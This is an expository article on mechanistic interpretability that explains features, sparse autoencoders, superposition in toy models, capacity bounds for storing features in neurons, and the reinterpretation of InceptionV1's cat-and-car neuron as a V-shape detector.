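# Whether features found in neural network internals are discrete, distributed or unstable

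## What a feature is, and four questions to ask of it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Its designers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training then sets the numerical weights that determine what each layer computes. An engineer who inspects those weights one at a time learns very little about why the network gives one answer rather than another. Interpretability researchers try to explain such behaviour, and those in mechanistic interpretability look for the explanation in the network's internal numbers as well as in its inputs and outputs.

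Explanations of a network's behavior in terms of its internals usually rely on features. A feature is a property of the input, such as Arabic script or the truth of a statement, that researchers take the network to represent by a pattern in its internal activity. Someone who explains a refusal by pointing to an active "harmful request" feature makes three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that the feature has reasonably clear boundaries, that it means the same thing from one conversation to the next, and that a colleague who repeated the analysis would find it too.

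### Activations, neurons and directions

The activation of a unit in a network is the number it takes on for a given input. The activations of a layer form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. If a layer has three units that take the values 3, 4 and 2 on some word, its activation vector is (3, 4, 2). Layers in real language models have thousands of units, but the arithmetic is the same.

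A neuron is a unit with its own nonlinearity, a simple function that bends its output. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Geometrically, each neuron is an axis of the space. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* describes it as a vector with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. A direction is any weighted combination of neurons. Each neuron is therefore a direction, but most directions mix several neurons. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) mixes the first two neurons and ignores the third. Multiplying it entry by entry with the activation vector (3, 4, 2) and adding the results shows how far the vector extends along that direction: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 5.

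Transformers, the networks behind current language models, complicate this picture slightly. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as two sums:

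h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

If a token enters a layer as (1, 1, 0), attention adds (2, 0, 1) and the MLP adds (0, 3, 1), then it leaves as (3, 4, 2).

Neurons sit inside the MLP, where the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. No such operation singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input. If an arbitrary invertible linear transformation is applied to the embeddings and undone in the weights that follow, the model behaves identically, although every coordinate now means something else. The paper reserves the word "neuron" for places with a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes the axes special. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so researchers can only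 look for directions there.

One way to find a direction is to start with a concept. A researcher collects examples with and without some property, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold. With the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a threshold of 2.5, it would classify the vector (3, 4, 2) as having the property, because their dot product, 5, exceeds 2.5. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers often turn to steering, in which they add or subtract a multiple of the direction from the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

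### Competing definitions

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that satisfying formal definitions are elusive. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and the components of circuits (small subnetworks that carry out a task) among the things called features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

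Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. Under this definition, "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat", and a neuron that fires on both detects one feature perfectly. They found this unsatisfying because cat and car seem like units, while their combination seems like a mixture. A narrower definition includes only properties that people understand. The same neuron is then polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. But this definition makes what counts as a feature depend on human vocabulary. A protein-folding network such as AlphaFold might represent a chemical structure that no chemist has described, and it would be odd to say that structure isn't a feature for that reason alone.

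*Toy Models of Superposition* prefers to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and concedes that this is slightly circular. The definition also assumes answers to some of the questions one might want to investigate. If every feature would have its own neuron in a large enough network, then features spread over many neurons only because the network is too small, and they are discrete by assumption because neurons are.

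Many later authors define features as directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), for instance, defines them as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts". This definition combines two claims, and either could be true without the other, as Lewis Smith points out in the discussion of his essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A network might represent only things humans can understand, but in a more complicated format than directions, or it might use directions throughout, most of which no human could understand. The claim about format is called the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that networks represent some concepts as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts this way.

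*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a representation, which cannot be disentangled into simpler factors. This definition works only if disentangling eventually reaches factors that cannot be split further. Barez and colleagues allow a wider range of shapes but set stricter requirements for function. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, possibly a curve or a surface (a manifold), whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects how that concept shows up in the model's behaviour.

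The choice of definition affects what counts as a feature. If a network lays out the days of the week around a circle, someone who equates features with directions has to describe the circle as two features, one for each axis of its plane, or perhaps as seven. Under the definition of Barez and colleagues, it can be a single feature. A direction that a probe can use but that makes no difference to the output would not count as a feature under their definition, though it would under several of the others. It seems wiser to keep to the loose sense, a property that researchers take the network to represent by some pattern, and let experiments determine the pattern's shape.

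### The sparse autoencoder

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. The best-known tool for searching without a list of concepts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network trained on the activations of the first. Its job is to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the target as

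x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where x is the activation vector, b a constant offset, each d a direction of length 1, and each f(x) the strength with which that direction is present. The whole list of directions is the dictionary. It is normally much longer than the number of neurons, because researchers suspect superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons along directions that are not perpendicular. Each entry in the list, with its strength, is a latent.

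A toy dictionary for the three-neuron layer has four directions: (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of weights, with one row per latent, and adds a bias. In this example the rows equal the four directions and the biases are zero, though in practice training sets both. For the vector (3, 4, 2), the encoder gives 5, 2, 0 and −0.8. ReLU turns the negative value into zero, which leaves 5, 2, 0 and 0, so two latents are active. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results, which reconstructs the vector exactly: 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2).

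Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = (squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the latents' activations)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They usually penalise the sum of activations, called the L1 norm, instead. This requires keeping the directions at a fixed length. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink all the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

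The substitute also has a drawback. In the toy case with λ = 1, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 7 = 7. Lowering the two active latents to 4.5 and 1.5 changes the reconstruction to (2.7, 3.6, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.5 and a penalty of 6. This reduces the total loss to 6.5, so training favours activations that are systematically too small. Several variants avoid this shrinkage. A top-k autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input. A batch top-k autoencoder fixes the average number of active latents per input over a batch, so some inputs can have more than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

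Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful algorithms for finding the sparse combination because they worried that these might extract features from the activations that the language model itself cannot extract. They used an encoder with one matrix and one ReLU, which resembles an MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be roughly comparable to that of the network under study.

The loss rewards faithful and sparse reconstruction, and neither term measures meaning. Training relies on the assumption that what is sparse will tend to be interpretable, but a latent that responds to nothing coherent can still lower the loss. It therefore helps to call an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary a "latent" and to reserve "feature" for what the network represents, if there is such a thing. Many papers call latents "SAE features", which presupposes that the autoencoder has found what the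 network represents. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Four questions

We can ask four questions of any proposed feature. Is it crisp, meaning that it has clear boundaries? Is it spread over many neurons? Does its meaning depend on context? Does it reappear when someone searches for it again? The answers need not go together. For example, a crisp feature could still involve a thousand neurons.

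Crispness covers two ideas, because "discrete" has two senses. A feature can be discrete because it is either on or off, rather than present to a degree, or because it is one item in a countable list, rather than a point on a continuum. It can be discrete in one sense but not the other. Arabic script may be an item on a list and still register more or less strongly. A temperature of 21.4 degrees lies on a continuous scale, but a sentence either mentions it or does not.

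To test for on-or-off behaviour, one can plot the activations over a large body of text and see whether they fall into two separate clumps. With a sparse autoencoder, only the spread of the non-zero values is informative, because the autoencoder's own nonlinearity sets most latents to exactly zero on most inputs.

To test whether a feature is continuous, Chris Olah suggests in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) looking at the points in between. If a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the representation is continuous. He describes such a feature as an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. He also distinguishes being one-dimensional from being linear. Linear here means that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to scaling, so a circle of weekdays can be linear. An autoencoder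 alone can't show whether a feature is continuous, because its dictionary is finite whatever the network contains.

### Precision, recall and the automated score

Two numbers, precision and recall, measure how well a latent matches a named concept. Suppose that a text contains 200 Arabic tokens, and that a latent fires on 100 tokens, 80 of them Arabic. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, 80 out of 100, or 0.8. Recall is the share of the concept's instances that the latent catches, 80 out of 200, or 0.4. A researcher who inspects only the tokens where the latent fires will see the 20 false alarms but none of the 120 misses, so the latent will look like a fairly good Arabic detector. Anyone who assumed that a passage contained no Arabic because the latent didn't fire would often be wrong.

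Precision and recall both depend on the threshold for "firing". If the latent fired on only 50 tokens at a higher threshold, all of them Arabic, precision would rise to 1 and recall would fall to 0.25. Precision also depends on the test text, because a larger share of the latent's firings will be false alarms where Arabic is rare. Readers need to know both the threshold and the test text to interpret a reported figure.

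Anthropic's researchers call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity". (In medical statistics, specificity is instead the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative.) They explain that recall is harder to measure because precision requires checking only the cases where the latent fired, whereas recall requires finding every instance of the concept, which for a vague topic means judging a whole corpus. To measure recall, they had the language model Claude rate how relevant a concept was to each of many snippets, from 0 to 10, and then counted how often the latent fired on the relevant ones.

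All this requires a description of what the latent responds to, and a dictionary may hold millions of latents. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write such descriptions for neurons. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the procedure. GPT-4 receives passages together with a neuron's activations and writes an explanation, which it then uses to simulate how the neuron would behave. The researchers compare the simulated activations with the actual ones, and the agreement between them is the automated interpretability score.

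A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision and low recall. EleutherAI judges that simulation scoring, which correlates predicted activations with actual ones, favours recall and so penalises broad descriptions only lightly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five scoring methods that need less compute. In detection scoring, as *Group-SAE* (2024) summarises it, a second model receives the description and picks out the passages on which the latent fires. In fuzzing, it picks out the individual tokens. Intervention scoring, another of the five, concerns the effects of changing the latent's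 value.

The score depends on both the latent and its description. A low score may mean that the latent responds to a mix of unrelated things, or that the language model wrote a poor description of something coherent. A high score shows that the description predicts the latent's firing on the test passages, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the latent.

### Neurons, contexts and repeated searches

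To find out how widely a direction is spread over neurons, one can compare it with each neuron's axis. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 with the three neurons, so the first two share it. The direction (0, 0, 1) has similarities of 0, 0 and 1, so the third neuron carries it alone. Spread concerns how many neurons one feature involves, which is different from polysemanticity, the number of features one neuron responds to. A second check compares how well the best single neuron and the latent detect the concept, measured by precision and recall. Neither check makes sense in the residual stream, which has no neurons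 to compare with.

A feature depends on context if what its pattern stands for changes from one context to another. This is different from ambiguity. The word "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, and a reader needs the sentence to tell which. Barez and colleagues note that this is compatible with a stable concept, as long as "financial institution" remains the same unit of information wherever it occurs. Elhage and colleagues call the opposite of context dependence decomposability, which means that each feature's meaning does not depend on the values of the others. They regard it as the most important property a representation can have, because without it nobody could study a network piece by piece.

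To test whether a feature holds across settings, one can compute precision and recall separately for different kinds of text, or train a probe in one setting and test it in another. If the probe's accuracy in the new setting is near chance (50 per cent for a balanced yes-or-no property), the direction no longer carries the information. If accuracy is well below chance, the direction carries the information with its sign reversed, which is worse for a monitoring tool.

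To test whether a feature reappears, a researcher trains a second autoencoder on the same activations, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. The researcher then pairs each direction in one dictionary with a direction in the other and uses cosine similarity to measure how alike they are. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in absolute value, so 0.5 is far above chance but still well below 1, the value for identical directions.

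The directions in two separately trained networks can't be meaningfully compared by cosine, because the networks' neurons have no common order. Researchers have to compare how two latents fire over the same text instead. When a latent fails to reappear after retraining, the explanation depends on whether the researcher retrained the language model or the autoencoder. If the language model stayed the same and only the autoencoder's seed changed, the difference between the dictionaries comes from the autoencoder's training.

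## A small network that stores five features in two neurons

A sparse autoencoder's long dictionary makes sense only if a layer can hold more features than it has neurons. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. A third direction overlaps with at least one of the others, so reading one feature picks up part of another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent extra features despite this interference when it harms performance less than leaving those features out. Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in networks small enough to draw.

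### The model

The question was whether a network could squeeze a list of features through a smaller number of hidden units and recover them on the other side. Take five features and two hidden units. The input x is a list of five numbers, one for the strength of each feature, and the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has two rows and five columns. The hidden layer stores feature i along the direction given by column i, written Wᵢ. To reconstruct the features, the network multiplies h by the transposed matrix Wᵀ, which takes the dot product of h with each column, then adds one bias per feature from b and applies the ReLU. The hidden units have no nonlinearity, so strictly speaking they are dimensions, not neurons.

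Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance represents how much a feature helps with the task. For a network that tells dog breeds apart, for example, a floppy ear matters more than most things in the picture.

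When all five features were nearly always present, the network learned perpendicular directions for the two most important ones and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stored only the two most important features, however sparse the features were.

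### Why the ReLU makes the difference

For the version without ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises whenever two directions overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative. In this case it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. With ReLU, and with a single feature active at full strength, the second term becomes

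Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

ReLU now sets a negative overlap to 0, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive one. The simplest case has two features in one dimension, with W = (1, −1). Feature 1 alone gives h = 1 and readings of 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. Feature 2 alone gives h = −1 and outputs of 0 and 1. If both features are on at full strength, h is 0 and so are both outputs.

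Such collisions matter less when features are rarer. Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off with two features in one dimension, varying the sparsity of both and the importance of the second. The trained network represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, and their calculations showed abrupt switches between these solutions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who reproduced the core results, solved the loss exactly for the case without biases and found that some of the changes are smooth. He also found that when both features are important and common, there is another solution in which they point the same way, so the hidden unit holds only their sum.

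### The pentagon, worked through

Five vectors of length 1 point at angles of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and all other pairs have cos 144° = −0.809. The table gives the readings for three inputs, with every active feature at strength 1.

| Features on | Dot products with features 1 to 5 | Output with a bias of −0.309 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
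| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is on, its two neighbours give false readings of 0.309. The bias removes these but also lowers the true reading to 0.691. Lengthening the vectors to about 1.20 and setting the bias to −0.447 corrects this, so that feature 1 reads exactly 1 and the others read 0. Elhage and colleagues found the same compensation in trained networks, which combined a slight negative bias with larger weights. The correction is exact only when a feature is fully on. At these settings, a feature present at 0.5 reads 0.276, and one below 0.309 reads 0.

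When features 1 and 3 are both active, the network outputs the wrong feature. Each lowers the other's reading to 0.191 and adds 0.309 to the reading of feature 2, which lies between them. After the bias, only feature 2 has a non-zero output, even though it is absent. A better decoder would not help, because the hidden vector for features 1 and 3, (0.191, 0.588), is exactly the same as the one for feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.618.

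This is tolerable only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is on in 20 per cent of inputs, and two or more are on in about 2 per cent. Half of the possible pairs are neighbours, which the network recovers fairly well. If each feature is instead on half the time, two or more are on in 81 per cent of inputs.

We can calculate the expected squared error of both strategies if features are either fully on or off and equally important. The first strategy keeps two features perfectly and always guesses the average for the other three. The second is the pentagon with the longer vectors. When each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, the error is 0.14 for the first strategy and 0.03 for the pentagon. When each is on half the time, the error is 0.75 for the first strategy and 1.5 for the pentagon.

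### Regular shapes and merged features

The pentagon is one of several regular arrangements. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each feature scores 2/5. The measured values clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/3 for triangles.

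So storage can be discrete in one respect even when no feature has its own neuron. But the regularity depends on the features being alike. When the researchers made one of five features gradually rarer, the pentagon first became distorted. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the arrangement abruptly changed to two opposite pairs, leaving that feature out.

Correlations between features also change the arrangement. Features that always occurred together ended up perpendicular if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. This fits the table, since neighbouring features can still be recovered when both are on. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other. If there was too little room for two correlated features a and b, training sometimes merged them into the single direction (a + b)/√2. Anyone studying that network would find one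 feature where the data contained two, and couldn't tell from the hidden layer that anything was missing.

These results show that overlapping storage can help a network and that ordinary training finds it when it does, but not that language models store features this way. Elhage and colleagues set the conditions by hand. The features were sparse, known in advance and more numerous than the hidden units, and the basic model only had to reproduce them. They expected superposition and mixed neurons to carry over to real networks but were much less confident about the geometry. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, which replicated several of the experiments, reported that the boundaries between the strategies looked quite different with other activation functions.

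### Mixed neurons with and without superposition

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer so that its units would be neurons in the strict sense. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron held one feature when features were on at least half the time. When features were on between roughly 20 and 50 per cent of the time, three neurons held one feature each, and the other two shared three features in a kind of binary code. When features were on at most 4 per cent of the time, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

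The hidden ReLU was not useful in that network, so the researchers also trained one to compute absolute values, which requires it. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features unless features share neurons. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron responded to a single feature (was monosemantic) when the features were common. When each feature was active only once in a thousand inputs, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron looks monosemantic to someone who checks only its strongest activations.

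Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, because polysemanticity describes a single neuron and superposition means that a whole layer stores more features than it has neurons.

Rotating the feature directions can make each neuron respond to several features without making the features interfere. If feature A is stored along (0.6, 0.8) and feature B along (0.8, −0.6), both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular. With A and B both on, the layer holds (1.4, 0.2), and its dot products with the two directions recover exactly 1 and 1. ReLU would clip the negative entry in B's direction, but a positive bias can keep both neurons above zero, where they behave linearly. Training produced this result when Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer of the ten-feature network a bias.

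Mixing can also arise by accident, even in networks wide enough to give every feature its own perpendicular direction. Lecomte and colleagues, whose results *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises, found that random starting weights can tie several features to the same neuron, and that noise or a penalty favouring sparse activations can keep them there. They called this incidental polysemanticity. Their theory covers simplified settings, and they also observed the effect in networks they trained.

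*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier work had not checked whether the examples that activate a mixed neuron share a word form. A neuron that fires on both senses of "bank", for instance, may be responding to the word itself rather than to its two meanings.

Overlapping directions don't prove superposition either. Suppose feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. Reading A with the vector (1, −1.333) and B with (0, 1.667) recovers both perfectly, because each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. There are still only two features in two dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore requires researchers who claim superposition to show that a stated decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions, which a list of labels for mixed neurons doesn't show.

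### How many features fit

In the pentagon, five features fit into two dimensions as long as only one is on at a time. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many neurons, d, a layer needs for m features if at most k are active at once. They separate two claims that people often conflate when discussing linear features. Linear representation means that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, as in h = Wx. Linear access means that each feature has a fixed vector whose dot product with the activations gives the feature's strength to within an error ε.

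With linear representation alone, and any decoding algorithm allowed, older results from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that a number of neurons proportional to

k log(m/k)

is enough. Linear access is more expensive. Garg and colleagues prove that a number proportional to k² log m suffices, and that any solution needs at least a number proportional to

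(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

The constants depend on ε, and the lower bound assumes that ε is greater than √5 × k^(3/2) / √m, a mild condition when m is large. The two bounds are close, so the requirement grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. With an unrestricted decoder, it grows only about linearly.

The upper bound comes from choosing the feature directions at random. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all pairs will be close to perpendicular, and with enough dimensions every pair has a dot product below ε/k. If at most k features are active, they then disturb a reading by less than k × ε/k = ε in total. Using the explicit constants in the proof, about 22,000 neurons are enough for a million features with ten active at once and an error below 0.5. A billion features would take about 33,000 neurons, and a million features with twenty active at once would take about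 88,000.

The lower bound holds because, with too few neurons, some feature's reading vector must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other features' directions. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so if those k features are all on, their errors add up to more than ε. The pentagon fails in the same way at k = 2, where two neighbours push up the reading of the feature between them. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help much. For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for any readout that applies a threshold to a dot product, provided k is below √m.

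The number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width if k, the number of features active at once, stays fixed as features are added. Elhage and colleagues assumed instead that each feature is on with a fixed probability p, so adding features also means more are active at once. A layer then needs a number of dimensions at least proportional to m × p × log(1/p), where m is the total number of features. Its capacity grows only in proportion to its width, though it can still hold more features if they are rarer. Which assumption suits language better is an open empirical question. A sentence may touch on only a few topics however many topics there are, but finer distinctions could also add to the number of features active at every word.

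The requirement to read every combination of k features correctly is also stricter than anything training imposes. The pentagon gets half of all pairs wrong and still does better than clean storage when features are rare, so a trained network might exceed these limits by failing on combinations that rarely occur. The upper bound shows that suitable directions exist, but training may never find them. The next layer also can't use all the stored features at once. Garg and colleagues note that each of its neurons takes a single linear reading, so a layer of 22,000 neurons can't devote one to each of a million stored features.

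## Single neurons, from the cat-and-car neuron to language models

Elhage and colleagues knew every feature in their toy networks because they had put them there. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a network trained on photographs or text. A few neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, above all one in an image classifier, first persuaded many researchers that real networks use superposition. In October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata took back the interpretation of that neuron that he had helped to publish, along with much of the case for mixed neurons.

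### The neuron that fired on cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described some of its neurons in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay that proposed studying networks as circuits. Many of the neurons responded to one kind of thing, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog. But neuron 55 in layer 4e "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

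As evidence for this, Olah and colleagues collected the photographs on which the neuron fired most strongly. They also used feature visualisation, which starts from random pixels and adjusts them to maximise the neuron's activation. The resulting images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They therefore rejected the idea that the neuron was detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share.

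Such neurons were a serious obstacle to reading circuits. If a wheel neuron has a large positive weight to a car neuron, we can take the weight to mean that wheels are evidence for cars. But if both neurons have five meanings, the same weight could reflect any of 25 connections, and its value doesn't show which of them matter.

*Zoom In* also offered an explanation, which it called superposition. Olah and Cammarata had found a car detector whose signal seemed to spread in the next layer over neurons that mainly detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This would make sense for the same reason as the pentagon, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same part of a picture.

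### What counted as a readable neuron in 2023

Bills and colleagues applied their automated labelling to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. By their most generous measure, only 1.7 per cent of the neurons had a GPT-4 description that scored above 0.7, meaning that the activations simulated from it accounted for about half the variation in the actual ones. The test passages included those on which each neuron fired most strongly. With randomly chosen text alone, the share fell to about 0.2 per cent.

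A neuron can fail this test even if its behaviour makes sense. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on four passages out of ten, two containing the letters "iy" and two containing the phrase "do it yourself". If GPT-4 describes it as a detector of "iy", the simulation gets eight of the ten passages right, but its correlation with the actual activations is only 0.61.

Human raters had no more success with a much smaller network. Cammarata recalls that Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

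Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started with a concept and asked how few neurons they needed to detect it, rather than starting with a neuron and asking what it responds to. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works as well as one with many neurons, the concept has something like its own neuron. A common measure is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). A neuron with precision 0.8 and recall 0.4 has an F1 of 0.53.

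"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 concepts in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, some properties of the wider context, such as the language of the text, seemed to have dedicated neurons. In the early layers, word pairs such as "social security" were represented by combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated phrases. Whether a concept had its own neuron therefore varied by layer and by concept, and the 1.7 per cent figure doesn't reflect that variation.

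Even if a probe on a single neuron detects a feature accurately, the neuron may also respond to other features. If the test set contains only French and English prose, a neuron that fires on French and on chemical formulas will look like a perfect French detector.

### A V shape

In his essay of 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are mostly legible, and that researchers do not first have to untangle them with a second model such as a sparse autoencoder. He calls it an informal research essay and a working hypothesis. He had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the subject.

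Cammarata began to reinterpret neuron 4e:55 while looking at a grid of pictures he had seen hundreds of times. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes him as saying that he spent a few seconds asking what one thing the pictures might have in common, and saw that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

Anyone can find something in common among a list of pictures after seeing them, so the additional stimuli matter more than the common element itself. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that round shapes have the opposite effect. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*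 reports that the neuron does not fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

These cases separate the two hypotheses fairly well. A "cat or car" neuron would not be expected to fire on a pool table, and a neuron that had broadened from cats to other furry faces should have fired on the dobermann. But the cases don't show that a V is enough to activate the neuron. Testing that would require collecting V shapes of every kind, including letters, rooftops and mountain valleys, and counting how many activate it. In the terms used for latents, the published examples give some evidence about precision and less about recall.

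The evidence from 2020 still stands. The optimised images contained eyes, whiskers and shiny metal, and cat legs fit the V less obviously than cat faces do. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the underlying feature they share. This is more cautious than calling the neuron a V detector. It explains why the same neuron detects both cats and cars, and allows that the neuron may respond more strongly to them than to other pointed things.

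Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons of this type in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose or outline that appears across cars, dogs and other objects. He advises trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. He now thinks of neurons less as labels for objects and more as control flow, the parts of a program that decide which instructions run next. So he finds it useful to ask "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

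Hyperdimensional illustrates the idea with an invented neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The link between these seemingly unrelated things is that Italy produces all of them. But an inventive enough reader could find such a link in many random lists, so the label is useful only if it yields predictions that could fail, for instance that the neuron will fire on an Italian espresso machine but not on a German sports car.

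### How neurons acquire several meanings

Cammarata's general explanation for neurons with several meanings is "recursive generalization". As a neuron develops during training, he says, it grows offshoots as a branch grows smaller branches. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the trained neuron respond to only the first and last would think them unrelated, but Cammarata could see that "diy" connected them because he followed the neuron through training.

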